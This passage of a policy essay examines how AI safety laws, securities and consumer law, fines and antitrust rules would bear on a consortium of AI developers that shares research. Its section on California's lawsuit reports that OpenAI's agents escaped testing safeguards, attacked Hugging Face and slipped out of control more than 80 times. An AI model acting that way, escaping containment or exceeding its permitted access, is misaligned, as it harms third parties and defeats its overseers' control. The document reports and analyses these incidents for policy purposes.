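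In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's framework promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, and the Midas Project said the company had released models without publishing these tiers. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had tested the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million under SB 53.

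Outsiders can check whether a published report contains a risk tier, but they can't easily tell whether the tier is right. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Companies also write the frameworks themselves, and the vaguer their commitments are, the harder they are to violate.

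Illinois tries to fix the first of these problems. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer can redact the audit report before the state reads it, so a prosecutor could receive a finding without the evidence, as a consortium panel might.

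### What companies can still keep secret

If a developer discovers a training method that halves the compute it needs and tells nobody, it has probably broken none of the three state laws. The laws require risk assessments rather than training methods, and they let a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes. A developer that removes them must keep the original for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

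The EU comes closer to requiring disclosure. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers how they trained a model, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. But officials must protect trade secrets, so a rival would learn nothing from the documentation.

Most false capability claims also fall outside the state laws. A developer that reports 71% on a programming benchmark when its records show 58% probably hasn't made a claim about catastrophic risk. But a developer that falsely claims its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon could break all three laws once they are in force.

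These laws could still help a consortium check safety claims. Members already have to keep the unredacted originals, so the consortium agreement could let an inspector compare them with the members' confidential reports. If a member's statements to the state and to the consortium conflicted, at least one would need correcting.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged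 Safety Failures* (2026)).

The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company broke its own policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It learned about the attack from Hugging Face days later.

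In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone whose computers are connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests. The claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and IBTimes UK notes that the incidents aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from a serious intrusion to an agent visiting a website it shouldn't have, and the public can't tell how many there were of each.

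The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and, according to NPR, of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If a state with subpoena power can't get a full list of incidents, a private consortium shouldn't expect to get one by asking after something has gone wrong. Its members should agree when they join on what the list must include and on a penalty for refusing to produce it.

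OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the attack and would keep working constructively with the attorney general (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, including by monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give back money it obtained through unfair competition, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

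Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But a misleading statement can count many times if it reaches many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

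### False claims to investors and customers

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, whether about safety or anything else. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in a machine-learning system that chose investments, when it had no such system. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

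Under US securities law, a company takes less risk by staying silent about a result than by lying about it. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it made a statement misleading. A listed company that says nothing about a hidden training method is therefore probably safe from such a lawsuit, but if it tells investors it has shared every major result with its consortium, they can challenge that statement.

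A consortium could use this by requiring listed members to publish their quarterly certificates. Investors who lost money when a false certificate came to light might then sue the company, which would also face any penalty from the consortium. They would have to prove that the falsehood was deliberate or severely reckless, that it mattered to investors, and that it caused their losses.

Consumer-protection law covers what companies tell customers. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims without good evidence but did not fine it, because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can seek civil penalties if the company later violates the order.

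These laws give companies some reason not to overstate what their models can do. They do little to stop a member from understating its results to rivals, because the member may never repeat the lower figure to investors or customers.

### Fines compared with a lead

In the earlier examples, a hidden method earned its owner $100 million a month. The table shows how quickly that income would cover the largest fine under each law. The EU figure is based on an assumed company turnover of $50 billion in the previous year.

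| Fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | About 7 hours |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 22 hours |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion | 15 months |

Several violations would raise the state fines, but not by enough. New York's attorney general would have to prove 168 separate violations for the fines to reach $500 million. The $1,000 daily charge for an uncorrected disclosure statement is a hundredth of the late fee suggested earlier for the consortium.

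The EU's maximum fine could deter a company from taking a $500 million gain if the company had at least a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. But the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, which may be out of date for a fast-growing company. If turnover tripled from $20 billion to $60 billion in a year, the maximum would still be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce it.

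A company has other reasons to obey these laws. If it is found to have lied about safety, it could lose customers and government contracts, and a court can order it to stop the conduct as well as punish it. But the American fines alone are a minor expense for a company that expects to gain a lead worth billions.

### When competitors may share research

No public fine enforces a duty to share breakthroughs, so a consortium would have to rely on its own sanctions. Its rules would be agreements between competitors, and the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

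Courts normally judge research sharing under the rule of reason, because sharing can prevent duplicated work and lead to better products. The legal risk grows when the group includes nearly every serious competitor, or when members also exchange prices, costs or launch dates. A consortium's compute accounts and job lists would reveal a lot about costs and launches, so only the inspector should see them.

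The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research extra protection from antitrust law. Congress passed the original version in 1984, when companies feared that antitrust law would stop them from forming ventures like the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research ventures. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the notified conduct receives only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages.

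This protection has a serious gap for a club of AI developers, because the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that require members to share inventions developed outside the venture. The sample disclosure clause requires such sharing, since it applies to methods that members discover in their own laboratories. That wouldn't make the clause illegal, but the members might face triple damages if a court found it unreasonable. They could make the listed research a joint project and treat each member's work on it as part of the venture, but a court might not accept this if every member still paid for and directed its own work.

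Compulsory sharing can also weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth $500 million to a member that kept it and $300 million to one that had to share it. A $400 million research project would then be worth doing only without the sharing rule. The consortium could answer that members also receive nine rivals' results, and it could pay members for disclosures to make up the difference. It would need evidence that its members were doing as much research as before.

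In a 1969 antitrust case, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls, in which they shared patents for free, to avoid competing to develop better controls. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

A European case from 2021 may help show which kinds of cooperation between competitors antitrust law allows. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had held regular technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. They agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission objected to the agreement to hold the technology back, but accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, including joint development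 of software for the system.

The EU also automatically exempts many joint research agreements from its competition rules. But competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which a consortium of the leading AI developers would probably exceed. Such a consortium could still be legal, but it would have to justify its agreement individually.

### When exclusion becomes a boycott

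A company can usually choose its own business partners. But when competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, their refusal is a group boycott under antitrust law, and courts sometimes rule it illegal without weighing its benefits.

The Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers and manufacturers, tried to stop the copying of its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the Guild ran its own tribunals and fined members that broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941. It held that the boycott would be illegal even if copying the designs was unlawful, and it objected to a private group acting as a kind of government. A consortium with inspectors, a panel and billion-dollar penalties could face the same objection.

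Four years later, the Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by competing newspapers. Members shared their news with one another, but the agency's rules barred them from selling it to outsiders and made it hard for their direct rivals to join. An AI consortium would invite the same complaint if its members could vote to keep out a promising start-up.

Expelling a member isn't always an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, because cooperatives need rules to work. It said courts should apply the rule of reason unless the group has market power or controls something its rivals need in order to compete.

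The threat of expulsion deters a member most when the member can't compete without the others' results, but a court is also most likely to call the expulsion a boycott in that case. Expelling a leader that can manage alone is legally safer, but the threat hardly deters it. In the earlier example, expulsion cost an ordinary member $1.9 billion in future benefits. If that member proved the expulsion unlawful and the court counted the full loss as damages, tripling them would bring the award to $5.7 billion.

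The consortium can lower this risk by admitting any developer that meets published technical and security standards and by expelling members only for serious breaches of written rules. Independent arbitrators should decide on expulsion after a hearing, and an expelled company should have a way to return. The other members should remain free to do business with it. Pressing chipmakers or cloud companies to stop supplying it would be a much more dangerous kind of boycott. Governments can restrict chip sales as part of a treaty, but private competitors can't give themselves that power.

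### Does antitrust law block cooperation on safety?

Companies have reason to worry about antitrust law, because anyone harmed by an agreement can sue and good intentions may not protect the companies that made it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap work could make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A court might likewise reject a safety defense from developers that jointly agreed to limit their models' capabilities, as Jakub Pachocki proposed. In December 2024, the US authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

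Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, argue that some cooperation on AI safety could conflict with EU competition law, but that companies can design it to reduce the risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from properly sharing information about cyber threats. A warning that a model can help attackers is similar, since each developer can act on the warning and still compete on price and quality.

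In 1997 the Justice Department said it wouldn't challenge a plan by rivals to pool the patents needed for MPEG-2, a video-compression standard. An independent expert would decide which patents were essential, and the pool would license them to everyone on the same terms. An AI consortium could similarly have a neutral registrar and offer every qualified developer the same terms.

Fears about antitrust law are therefore mostly exaggerated for sharing safety findings or agreeing on common tests, but much more reasonable for jointly limiting capabilities or excluding a rival that depends on the shared results. A consortium could ask the Justice Department to review its rules before it starts, as the patent pool did. A favourable letter would state only the department's current intentions, and an expelled member could still sue. Only Congress could remove that risk, by passing an exemption, and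 it would probably want a public agency to supervise the consortium in return.
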